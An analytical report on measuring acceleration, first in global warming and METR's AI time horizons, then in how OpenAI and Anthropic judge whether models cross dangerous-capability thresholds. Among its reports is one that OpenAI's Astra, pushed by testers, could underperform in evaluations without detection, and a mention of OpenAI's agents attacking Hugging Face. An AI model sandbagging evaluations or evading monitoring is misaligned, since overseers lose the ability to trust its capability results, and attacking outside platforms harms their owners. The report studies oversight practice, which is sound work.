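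The researchers did not conclude that warming had stayed steady, because a real change could go undetected in such a short record. They estimated that an increase of about 35% in the warming rate that began around 2010 would become detectable only around 2035.

Foster and Rahmstorf (2026), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, used the same test but first removed some of the noise. They estimated how much El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun's output had warmed or cooled each month, allowing for delays, and subtracted these effects. They then tested for acceleration since 1970 in five data sets, using a searched two-piece fit and a quadratic curve, whose slope changes steadily. The two-piece fit was significant with over 99% confidence in all five, and the quadratic with over 98%. On the unadjusted data, neither test reached 95%, even with 2024 included.

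| Data set | Breakpoint | Latest rate, two-piece fit (°C per decade) | Latest rate, quadratic (°C per decade) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | April 2013 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| NOAA | February 2013 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| HadCRUT | January 2014 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Berkeley Earth | February 2014 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| ERA5 | February 2014 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

The two papers are compatible, since Beaulieu and colleagues had suggested that accounting for El Niño would allow earlier detection. Foster and Rahmstorf's result depends on whether they removed the natural swings correctly. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, considers their methods generally sound but objects that they ran their tests as if the adjustment were exact. Some natural variation remains in the adjusted data, and nobody knows how much, so the real confidence must be lower than 98 or 99%. Foster and Rahmstorf concede that the adjustment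 is imperfect and may have left some of El Niño's effect in 2023 and 2024.

The result depends heavily on those two years. Without them, the two-piece test reaches 95% only with the NASA and NOAA data. Foster and Rahmstorf reply that outliers can't explain the finding, because their adjustment lowers the 2024 temperature. But the adjustment hardly changes the 2023 temperature, which in the earlier study was higher than 99% of the values the trend predicted. If something else temporarily warmed that year, part of that warming would appear in the fit as a faster trend.

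Evidence from outside the temperature record still makes some acceleration likely. After the 2024 paper appeared, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office, pointed out that satellite and ocean measurements, which vary less from year to year than surface temperatures, already showed Earth gaining heat faster. Climate models also lead scientists to expect faster warming. In the simulations Lenssen examined, the average warming rate rose from 0.18 °C per decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30 °C in 2013–2025, although the ranges for the two periods overlapped. But Robert Lund, one of Beaulieu's co-authors, was still unsure in 2026 whether the rate had increased, according to Live Science.

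How much faster is much less clear. The quadratic fits put the recent rate at about 1.3 to 1.5 times the earlier 0.19 °C per decade, and the two-piece fits put it at 1.8 to 2.2 times. Foster and Rahmstorf say that the two shapes can't both be right, and they prefer the two-piece fit because straight lines through successive ten-year periods agree with it better. However, the two-piece fit tends to exaggerate the change, because a search places its break at the date where the slopes differ most clearly. Carbon Brief, a climate news site, reports other estimates of the recent rate of 0.27 °C per decade, which is close to the quadratic result. If governments had set a threshold at double the earlier pace of warming, whether the world had crossed it would depend on which of two reasonable curves they used.

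### Three doubling times for AI

METR's time horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so analysts fit a straight line to its logarithm. The slope is the number of doublings per day, so a shorter doubling time means a steeper line. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and fitted the trend from three starting dates. The last column uses each trend to project Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes one year ahead.

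| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks | Horizon a year after Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times | 93 hours |

The fit from 2019 mixes the two sets, because METR kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

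Growth has probably become faster, because windows that start later give shorter doubling times, with both the old and the new tasks. If the horizon had always grown at one rate, the three windows would give about the same doubling time. The three results are not independent evidence, though, since every window includes the newest models. A two-piece fit that separated the years before 2024 from those after would probably give a slope ratio higher than 196/89, or 2.2, because the fit from 2019 includes the fast recent years.

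The starting date also affects the estimated doubling time. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4, from March and November 2023, are 3.5 and 3.6 minutes. A window that starts in 2023 includes this flat period, while one that starts in 2024 omits it and begins near the point where the estimates start to rise. The 2024 window contains at most twelve models, and METR gives no interval for its doubling time.

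For the window from 2023, METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days, which excludes both 89 and 196. However, METR calculates its intervals by resampling the tasks and runs, so they show how much the result might change with other tasks, but not how much it depends on which models companies happened to release or on the choice of window.

Models released after March 2025 provide a fairer test, because METR's original paper, published that month, had already raised the possibility of faster growth since 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes on the new tasks. Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later, which implies a doubling time of about 113 days. Although both estimates have wide intervals, they support growth faster than the 196-day trend without confirming the 89-day pace.

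A faster pace could have started abruptly in 2024 or built up gradually. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's results, fits several shapes to the same data and concludes that the data can't show which is right. The distinction matters for forecasts because the doubling time stays at its new value after a single break but keeps shrinking under gradual acceleration.

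### What METR's corrections changed

On 3 March 2026, METR fixed an error in how it calculated horizons. METR estimates a model's horizon by fitting a curve that shows how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. A penalty in the calculation had made these curves too shallow, which lowered the horizons of weak models, raised those of strong ones, and made the trend over time look too steep (METR, 2026). The fix cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

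METR did not publish new doubling times for the three windows with this explanation, but the 20% cut should have only a modest effect on them. At an 89-day doubling time, the horizon doubles about six times in 18 months, and a 20% cut removes only a third of a doubling. If the cut applied in full to the newest models and not at all to the oldest, the doubling time would rise from 89 to roughly 94 days.

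Other choices could affect the trend more. In the same analysis, METR put the horizon of Opus 4.6 at just under 12 hours. Excluding publicly available tasks lowered it to about 7 hours, and a rough correction for errors in estimated task lengths lowered it further, to 5 hours 20 minutes. Together, the two changes remove more than one doubling, or over three months of progress at the 89-day pace. They affect earlier models much less, so they would make the recent trend less steep. METR calls the task-length correction very uncertain and considers the choice of tasks the largest source of error.

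An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how METR estimates the time people need for each task. A systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, which the unchanged slope helps explain. An error that grows with the length of the task could change the doubling time more, for example if METR had hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this.

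Newer models should eventually show which doubling time was closest, but METR's tasks are now too easy to measure them well. Starting from the January figure for Opus 4.5, the three trends predicted horizons of about 9, 11 and 15 hours by April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. METR's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for an early version of that model is weak evidence against the slowest trend and can't separate the other two. Since May, METR's page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable. At a doubling time of 89 days, horizons would grow from that of Opus 4.5 to this limit in less than five months, so METR's tasks would stop giving reliable estimates long before a tester had enough estimates to confirm the faster trend.

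## When should a threshold be treated as crossed because crossing cannot be ruled out?

METR's tasks became too easy before they could show which trend AI progress was following. Developers face the same problem when they test for dangerous capabilities, but they still have to decide how to treat the model. They can add safeguards only once the evidence shows that the model has crossed a threshold, or they can add them unless the evidence rules out a crossing.

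The rules agree when the whole 95% interval lies on one side of the threshold and disagree when the interval includes the threshold. For fifteen months in the monthly-testing example, a single test is more likely than not to produce an interval that includes the threshold, so the developer's decision during that time usually depends on where the burden of proof lies.

### Deriving the burden from the costs

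Let q be the probability that the model has crossed, given everything the developer knows. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 unit and a missed crossing costs L units. Acting is a mistake only if the model has not crossed, so its expected cost is 1 − q. Waiting is a mistake only if the model has crossed, so its expected cost is qL. Acting is cheaper when

q/(1 − q) > 1/L

The left side is the odds of a crossing. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the developer should act once a crossing is more likely than not. If a missed crossing is 100 times as bad as the other mistake, the developer should act once the odds reach 1 to 100, a probability of just under 1%.

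Either burden of proof implies a judgment about which error is worse. A developer who waits to act until a crossing is 95% likely is treating a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a miss, while one who keeps safeguards in place until the probability falls below 5% makes the opposite judgment.

The table converts the rule into scores for the monthly-testing example, where the threshold is 50 and single runs have a standard deviation of 4 points. It assumes the developer knows nothing about the score except the test result.

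| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Act when the probability exceeds | Action line, one run | Action line, mean of 4 runs | Action line, mean of 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 9% | 44.7 | 47.3 | 48.7 |
| 100 | 1% | 40.7 | 45.3 | 47.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 37.6 | 43.8 | 46.9 |

Nobody can measure L precisely, but the table shows that a rough figure is often enough. With four runs, raising L from 100 to 1,000 lowers the action line by only 1.5 points. The precision of the test matters more. If L is 100 and the developer runs the test once, the line is 40.7. The underlying score starts at 40, so the developer would start taking precautions almost immediately, more than nine months before the crossing. With sixteen runs, the score reaches the line a little over two months before the crossing.

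L also depends on what the developer would do. Extra logging does little harm if it turns out to be unnecessary, so a small chance of a crossing justifies it. Cancelling a release unnecessarily does far more harm, so it requires a higher probability of a crossing. A developer can therefore set several action lines for one threshold, so that less disruptive measures start first.

### How many clean tests it takes

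In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the cost-ratio rule to tests in which people try to make a model produce something harmful. The developer may deploy the model only if the odds that it is too risky are at most 1/L. If the odds start out even and L is 100, the tests have to reduce them by a factor of 100.

Kaur compares an unacceptable harm rate p with an acceptable one of half that rate. If n independent tests produce no harm, the odds that the model has the higher rate are multiplied by

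( (1 − p)/(1 − p/2) )ⁿ

The middle column below gives the number of clean tests at which this reaches 1/100. The last column gives a simpler figure, the number of tests at which a model with the higher rate would have only a 1% chance of a clean record.

| Unacceptable harm rate | Clean tests to cut the odds 100-fold | Clean tests until (1 − p)ⁿ reaches 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 | 459 |
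| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 | 46,050 |

The simpler calculation gives about half as many tests because it implicitly compares the risky model with one that never does harm and so always has a clean record. Kaur's acceptable model also does harm, but less often. At the first rate, the risky model had about a 1% chance of a clean record after 459 tests, and the acceptable model had about a 10% chance. A clean record is therefore only ten times as likely from the acceptable model, so the odds that the tested model is the risky one fall tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

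A model with an acceptable harm rate of 1 in 200 has only a 1% chance of getting through 915 tests without a harmful output, so a developer who insisted on a clean record would reject nearly every such model. It would be better to count the harmful outputs. Each one doubles the odds that the model has the higher rate, which cancels the evidence from about 138 clean tests. If the true rate is 1 in 200, testing until those odds have fallen a hundredfold takes about 3,000 tests on average.

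Requiring a wider gap between the acceptable and unacceptable rates of harm greatly reduces the number of tests needed. If an acceptable model does harm a tenth as often as an unacceptable one, 509 tests without harm are enough, and an acceptable model has a 60% chance of passing them all.

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 questions. That is plenty to detect a harm rate of 1 in 100, but a model with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would still show no harm 12% of the time. For rarer harms, the number of questions needed soon becomes impractical. These calculations also assume that the tests are independent, so suites with many variants of the same request need more questions.

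The starting odds matter as much as L. If the developer thinks the odds of unacceptable risk are 1 to 10, it needs only 458 clean tests at the first rate. If it thinks they are below 1 to 100, it needs none. An optimistic developer could satisfy the rule without running any tests, so Kaur wants developers to publish both L and their starting odds.

Skilled attackers can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of questions. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an expert campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign therefore divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, and three independent failures divide them by 729. A hundred related approaches tried by one expert are not independent, so they count as one campaign. To establish the 90% figure, the developer has to try the same methods on a model known to have the capability.

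If a model deliberately did badly in evaluations, its failures would no longer be good evidence that it lacked a capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform in evaluations undetected. This doesn't show that it would do so unprompted.

### Guard bands below the threshold

When metrologists want to avoid accepting a faulty item, they put the guard band inside the specification, a practice OIML's guide calls guarded acceptance. For a dangerous capability, the equivalent is to set an action line below the threshold.

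A gauge block stays the same length after an inspector has measured it, but the next AI model may be more capable than the last. The band therefore has to allow for growth as well:

action line = threshold − margin for error − growth before safeguards could take effect

Suppose the developer in the monthly example averages four runs and uses an L of 100, which gives a margin for error of 4.7 points. If the developer tests every three months and needs two more months to install safeguards, the score may grow by 5 points before the next decision could take effect. The action line is then about 40. If it tests every month and has the safeguards ready, it needs to allow for only 1 point of growth, and the line rises to about 44. Preparing safeguards in advance therefore helps the developer avoid switching them on too early.

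Gekker and colleagues recommend testing for abilities within a certain margin of the critical level, as well as at it, so that developers can follow a model's progress. Google DeepMind's early-warning alerts serve the same purpose. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the alert for help with cyberattacks without reaching the critical level. Google sped up its work on safeguards because a later version might reach that level within months.

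A band based on average growth can be too narrow for AI models, whose abilities may rise sharply from one release to the next. For example, OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High, the level below Critical in its safety framework. Astra, the next major model, reached Critical.

OpenAI has since proposed a rule that also depends on anticipating growth. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to exceed a set capability limit. OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous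 without appearing to approach the limit.

### What moved OpenAI's judgment on Astra

OpenAI used both burdens of proof in turn when it assessed Astra. A model crosses OpenAI's threshold for Critical cyber capability if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

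On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases this conclusion on internal evaluations over the previous few days and on expert assessments, but gives no scores. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* pointed out that the company still called its findings preliminary and had not classified Astra as Critical.

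OpenAI nevertheless acted at once. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all its uses as an agent. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs safeguards before release, while a Critical one also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have spent the testing period developing a possibly Critical model without the safeguards that such a model needs.

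On 1 September it designated Astra Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes evidence that came progressively closer to the definition:

- **A public benchmark.** Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws. This could not establish a crossing, because the first condition concerns unknown flaws and Astra might have seen some of the answers in training.
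- **A newer private set.** OpenAI assembled 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, all disclosed more recently. Astra gained the ability to run its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also discovered two unknown flaws and used them in an attack.
- **Expert-led tests.** Working against a hardened browser, Astra built a complete attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

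The expert-led tests are the most persuasive because Astra did much of what the threshold describes. Kaur's analysis helps explain why a few successes can matter more than thousands of failures. If a threshold concerns whether a model can do something at all, one reproducible success is strong evidence of a crossing, while a failure may only mean that the testers didn't find the right approach.

OpenAI still had to use judgment. The first condition refers to "many" critical systems and excludes human intervention, while the announcement describes expert-led attacks on a browser and an operating system and doesn't specify how much the experts contributed. These gaps would matter more if OpenAI had wanted to show that Astra was safe. The same evidence is more than enough under a rule that treats the threshold as crossed unless a crossing can be excluded.

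OpenAI made the formal designation 25 days after the first announcement, but it had already tightened its internal controls when Critical was only a possibility. The delay therefore did less damage than it would have under a rule that required proof before any action.

### Treating a model as having CB-1 capability

Anthropic has gone further and applied a precaution to a series of models without establishing that any of them has crossed the relevant threshold. Its policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and then use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses CB-2, which concerns new kinds of weapons, if it can replace the rare experts even a well-funded team would need.

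In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says it is hard to tell with full confidence whether a model has crossed the CB-1 threshold. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having crossed it because Opus 5 is broadly more capable than earlier models already treated this way, such as Sonnet 4.6. The resulting safeguards include classifiers that check conversations in real time, security against theft of the model, and a programme that pays people to report ways around the protections.

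Anthropic argues that whether a model has crossed the threshold matters less once the necessary safeguards are in place. The cost-ratio rule supports this up to a point. Extending existing safeguards to another model costs much less than building the first set, so a false alarm costs less, L rises, and the developer should act at lower odds that the model has crossed.

But the argument depends on the safeguards working, and Anthropic describes the remaining catastrophic risk in this category as low but not negligible. If a model has crossed CB-1, each safeguard failure is more dangerous, so whether it has crossed still affects how strong the safeguards need to be. Others also need to know what models can do, such as governments planning their defences.

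For CB-2, Anthropic reaches a definite verdict that Opus 5 has not crossed the threshold. Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on automated tests, and slightly better on some, but Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger in this area. The comparison supports the verdict only if Mythos 5 is itself below the threshold, as Anthropic had judged earlier. If that judgment was wrong, clearing every weaker model would repeat the mistake. Comparisons between models are more cautious for CB-1, because treating every stronger model as crossed may extend a precaution that isn't needed.

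Anthropic can't reach these verdicts from test scores alone. For example, Opus 5 scored 0.802 on a test with a marker of 0.80. The marker is a point on that test's scale, whereas the threshold concerns what a person could accomplish with the model's help. A score on a computerised test, whether 0.802 or 0.798, doesn't show whether someone could obtain the materials or do the laboratory work.

The margin is also so small that, if the score came from independent right-or-wrong questions, Anthropic would need about 150,000 of them for the 95% interval to lie entirely above 0.80. The result is best treated as one of several reasons for caution.

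### When models pass the rule-out tests

Developers often use a rule-out test, which should be easier than the dangerous activity. A model that fails the test probably lacks the capability, but one that passes may or may not have it.

Suppose 99% of models with the dangerous capability pass an easier test, but only 10% of those without it do. A failure then divides the odds of a crossing by 90, which may be enough to meet the cost-ratio rule. As models improve, more of those without the capability can pass the test. Once 95% of them do, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.04, and models without the capability fail too rarely for the developer to rely on the test to rule out a crossing.

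Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both passed the 300-fold line on the kernel task, one of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability. These results don't show that either model could do a researcher's job, but they don't rule it out.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic then relied mainly on its survey of 16 staff about replacing an entry-level researcher. Five said yes at first, but none did after follow-up questions. Colleagues share much of the same experience and can all be wrong together, so the share who say yes is not a probability. As a rough guide, though, five yeses and eleven noes give odds of about 1 to 2. Under the cost-ratio rule, those odds would justify action if a missed crossing were even three times as bad as a false alarm. To bring the odds below 1 to 100, Anthropic would have to be almost certain that all five had been mistaken.

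Clearing a model whenever most staff say it has not crossed the threshold is far too weak a rule for a serious danger. It lets the developer wait until a crossing is about as likely as not, which makes sense only if missing a crossing and wrongly declaring one are equally bad. If a quarter of well-informed staff believe that a model can replace a junior colleague, the developer has good reason to investigate before ruling that out.

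For Opus 5, Anthropic again based part of its verdict on a judgment about its own work. It concluded that the model was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers and had not crossed the acceleration threshold. It also considered the trend in AECI, internal measures of acceleration, and test results.

Such a judgment can catch problems that a short automated test misses, because staff use the model for weeks on the work that the threshold concerns. But outsiders can't repeat their experience, nobody knows how often the judgment is wrong, and the company has an interest in the answer. Anthropic could reduce these problems by publishing the exact questions, giving every respondent enough time with the model, and letting an outside group question the staff who say no as well as those who say yes.

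Harder tests would also help for a while. A task that takes a competent researcher one or two weeks is more like real research than one that takes a day, and a model's failure on it would again be informative. Such tasks are expensive to build, and a better model may soon pass them too.

Anthropic says it may omit expensive studies, such as trials of how much a model helps people, when the model doesn't advance the frontier and the results are unlikely to change its assessment. This is reasonable if the same safeguards would apply either way, but it also means Anthropic doesn't collect evidence that might one day justify removing those safeguards.

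### The cost of keeping a precaution

Precautions can take a lot of computing power and delay research even when they are right. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Eleven days after the first announcement about Astra, a significant number of research tasks were still on hold. OpenAI had also paused one kind of training for two weeks and postponed its largest planned run. The Critical threshold was not the only reason for these measures, because OpenAI was also responding to its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

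Treating a threshold as crossed also burdens users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity work and long tasks unrelated to security. It expected more interruptions at launch than it ultimately wanted. Delaying a tool that defenders need can leave systems open to attack, so a false alarm can create some security risk as well as lost revenue.

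Competition makes precaution harder to sustain. InfoCom reports that OpenAI describes its pauses as costly while it doesn't know whether other companies follow comparable standards. Common rules would reduce the competitive disadvantage, but the precautions would still be costly.

Precautionary safeguards are likely to become permanent when models keep improving and tests can no longer rule out a crossing. Suppose unnecessary safeguards do 1 unit of harm a month, a missed crossing does 100, and the probability of a crossing is 10%. The expected harm is 10 units a month without safeguards and 0.9 with them, so the developer should keep them. This doesn't change over time, because both kinds of harm continue to accumulate.

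The longer the safeguards stay in place, the more valuable better evidence becomes. With a 90% chance that the safeguards are unnecessary, the expected waste over two years is 21.6 units. A test that reliably settled the question at the start would be worth up to that amount, or nearly two years of the safeguards' cost. A long precaution is therefore a reason to pay for a better test, but a poor reason to drop the safeguards while the odds are unchanged.

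OpenAI has begun to move away from tying every precaution to a threshold. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI accepts that such measures will slow its releases but expects them to give it more confidence in proceeding safely.

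This places the burden of proof on the developer even when no test has come near a threshold. It also avoids arguments over whether 0.802 counts as a crossing. But somebody still has to decide how much evidence is enough. And a safety case that relies on a model's failure to do something dangerous needs the same large samples or skilled attackers as a rule-out test.

Measures that take little effort and are easy to reverse, such as monitoring, are good candidates for a permanent rule. More burdensome measures need a review date and a statement of what evidence would end them. Further testing settled the question for Astra in less than a month. There is no such prospect for CB-1 at present, because Anthropic extends the precaution to each more capable model and has not established whether the earlier ones crossed the threshold.

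## Has AI progress at Anthropic crossed the company's twofold threshold?

Anthropic based its declaration of 10 November 2026 on what it expects from future models, and whether the pace of progress has already doubled is still in dispute. METR, which spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data, estimates the recent pace at 1.9 times the earlier one, but the true figure could easily be well below or well above 2.

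Anthropic set this threshold because AI models that speed up AI research could help build better models, which would speed up the research further. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and it could produce dangerous capabilities before anyone had safeguards ready.

### Twice as fast as what?

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy applied when the company announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its baseline was the pace of AI progress from 2018 to 2024, and a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of that progress into one. The July version replaced that baseline with two others. Progress has to be twice as fast as Anthropic "would expect" if AI contributed little to its research, and also twice as fast as the quickest extended progress the company has seen when AI contributed little.

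Progress had probably already sped up for other reasons, which makes the new baseline harder to beat. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index rose roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, up from 8 before. That is about 90% faster, so by the end of 2025 the industry was moving at nearly twice its older pace. AI can't have caused all of the speedup, because it began when models could do little research. Under the old wording, people who disagreed about whether the threshold had been crossed were therefore likely to end up arguing about what had caused the speedup.

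The July version has a looser test for what caused the doubling. As Zinner explains, it only has to be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of it. It must also seem likely that progress will accelerate further if the trend continues. The doubling can be one that Anthropic will "observe or expect".

A model can also meet the policy's threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says that even its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, does not seem close to replacing them, so the dispute is about the pace of progress.

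### How benchmark scores become a pace

AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α. The steepness describes how sharply a benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / ( 1 + e^(−α(C − D)) )

A program searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. Because many models share some benchmarks, Epoch AI can compare two models that were never tested on the same one. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

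AECI applies this method to Anthropic's own results, including those of unreleased models. The newest models have the most influence on the later slope in a two-piece fit to the scores, but their scores are often the least certain. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 gets half the questions right, and chance alone makes its estimated capability uncertain by about 2 points. A model at 180 gets 95% right, and the uncertainty is 4.6 points, because near the top of the test a large gain in capability barely changes the score. Harder benchmarks would solve this problem, but developers have to keep building them.

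A deeper difficulty is that the slope ratio depends on whether a point near 170 represents as much progress as a point near 130, which no experiment can establish. The index's arbitrary zero and unit don't matter, because they cancel out of the ratio. But a ratio of 1.9 would really be 1.7 if the upper points represented 10% less progress, and 2.1 if they represented 10% more. "Twice as fast" is therefore partly a convention of the index, unlike a doubling in degrees of warming per decade.

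### Mythos Preview and the question of cause

Mythos Preview scored well above the earlier trend. In its system card, Anthropic fitted the two-piece line using several different breakpoint dates and got slope ratios from 1.86 to 4.3, so whether the pace had doubled depended only on the date chosen.

A single strong model can easily produce such a range. Suppose scores had been rising by 15 points a year and a new model scores 10 points above that trend. If the breakpoint is a year before its release and no other model came out in between, the later slope is 25 points a year and the ratio is 1.7. The ratio is 2.3 if the breakpoint is six months before the release and 3.7 if it is three months before, because the same 10 extra points are spread over less time.

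Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, for these reasons:

- **Humans had made the advances.** Anthropic interviewed the researchers behind the gains it could identify, and they had worked without significant help from the weaker models available at the time.
- **Early success stories shrank on inspection.** Staff had credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions. When Anthropic followed these up, the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or the model had carried out an approach that a human had specified.
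- **Productivity is not progress.** Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But research also needs computing power to test ideas, and Anthropic thought that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large.
- **The model could not replace its researchers.** In daily use it did not seem close to substituting for them, especially the senior ones.

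The interviews are the most direct evidence about the cause, but outsiders can't check them because Anthropic kept the advances secret. They also cover only what older models contributed to building Mythos Preview, not what Mythos Preview would contribute to its successors.

To make the productivity argument more exact, suppose the pace of progress is proportional to some power of staff productivity. If a fortyfold gain doubles the pace, the power is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain makes progress only 1.3 times as fast, which is far from 2. But that power is Anthropic's guess. If it were 0.5, a fourfold gain would double the pace.

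Anthropic also asked 18 staff whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as happened with Opus 4.6.

A month later, in May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of such surveys in the company's February risk report. It thought the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small and the questions were poorly worded and framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before it replaced anyone. This objection weakens the last of Anthropic's reasons for clearing Mythos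 Preview, because a model that can't do a researcher's job may still double the researcher's output.

### Less room below the line

Over the following months, Anthropic's estimates came closer to the threshold, but the company did not declare that any model had crossed it. Staff using Mythos 5, released in June, reported roughly sixfold productivity gains. In July, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was still below the threshold.

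Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August. The company said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic kept its rating for the risk from automated research at "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company was less confident in this view than before, because its best task-based tests had become too easy.

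Zinner also reports that Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had produced the 2025 speed-up, but now considered AI a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. If AI took over enough of the work, a pace that humans had achieved could therefore count towards the threshold later without getting any faster.

Later system cards contained higher figures. Mowshowitz cites an estimate of at least 1.5 from the September card for Opus 5.5 and one of about 1.7 from a later card for a Haiku model. On 2 November, Anthropic warned in an amended prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, the company also said it did not currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design new frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding.

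### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published its assessment three days later. Its researchers had worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's text. They had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, internal surveys, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. They also interviewed about 15 key employees.

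METR's estimate of 1.9 describes the growth of AECI scores since October 2025 and has a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that training compute, the computing power used to build a model, did not start growing faster and so did not cause the change. It also found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it has limited confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information arrived.

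METR's overall judgement is less precise than the statistical result. Most of the team believe Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. This judgement covers well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a checkable result. Progress on vaguer work could be faster or slower.

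METR says it may have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had recently risen again and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects. It says it may also have overestimated the acceleration, because AECI concentrates on tasks that are easy to verify and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Readers can't weigh most of this themselves. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing the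 causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

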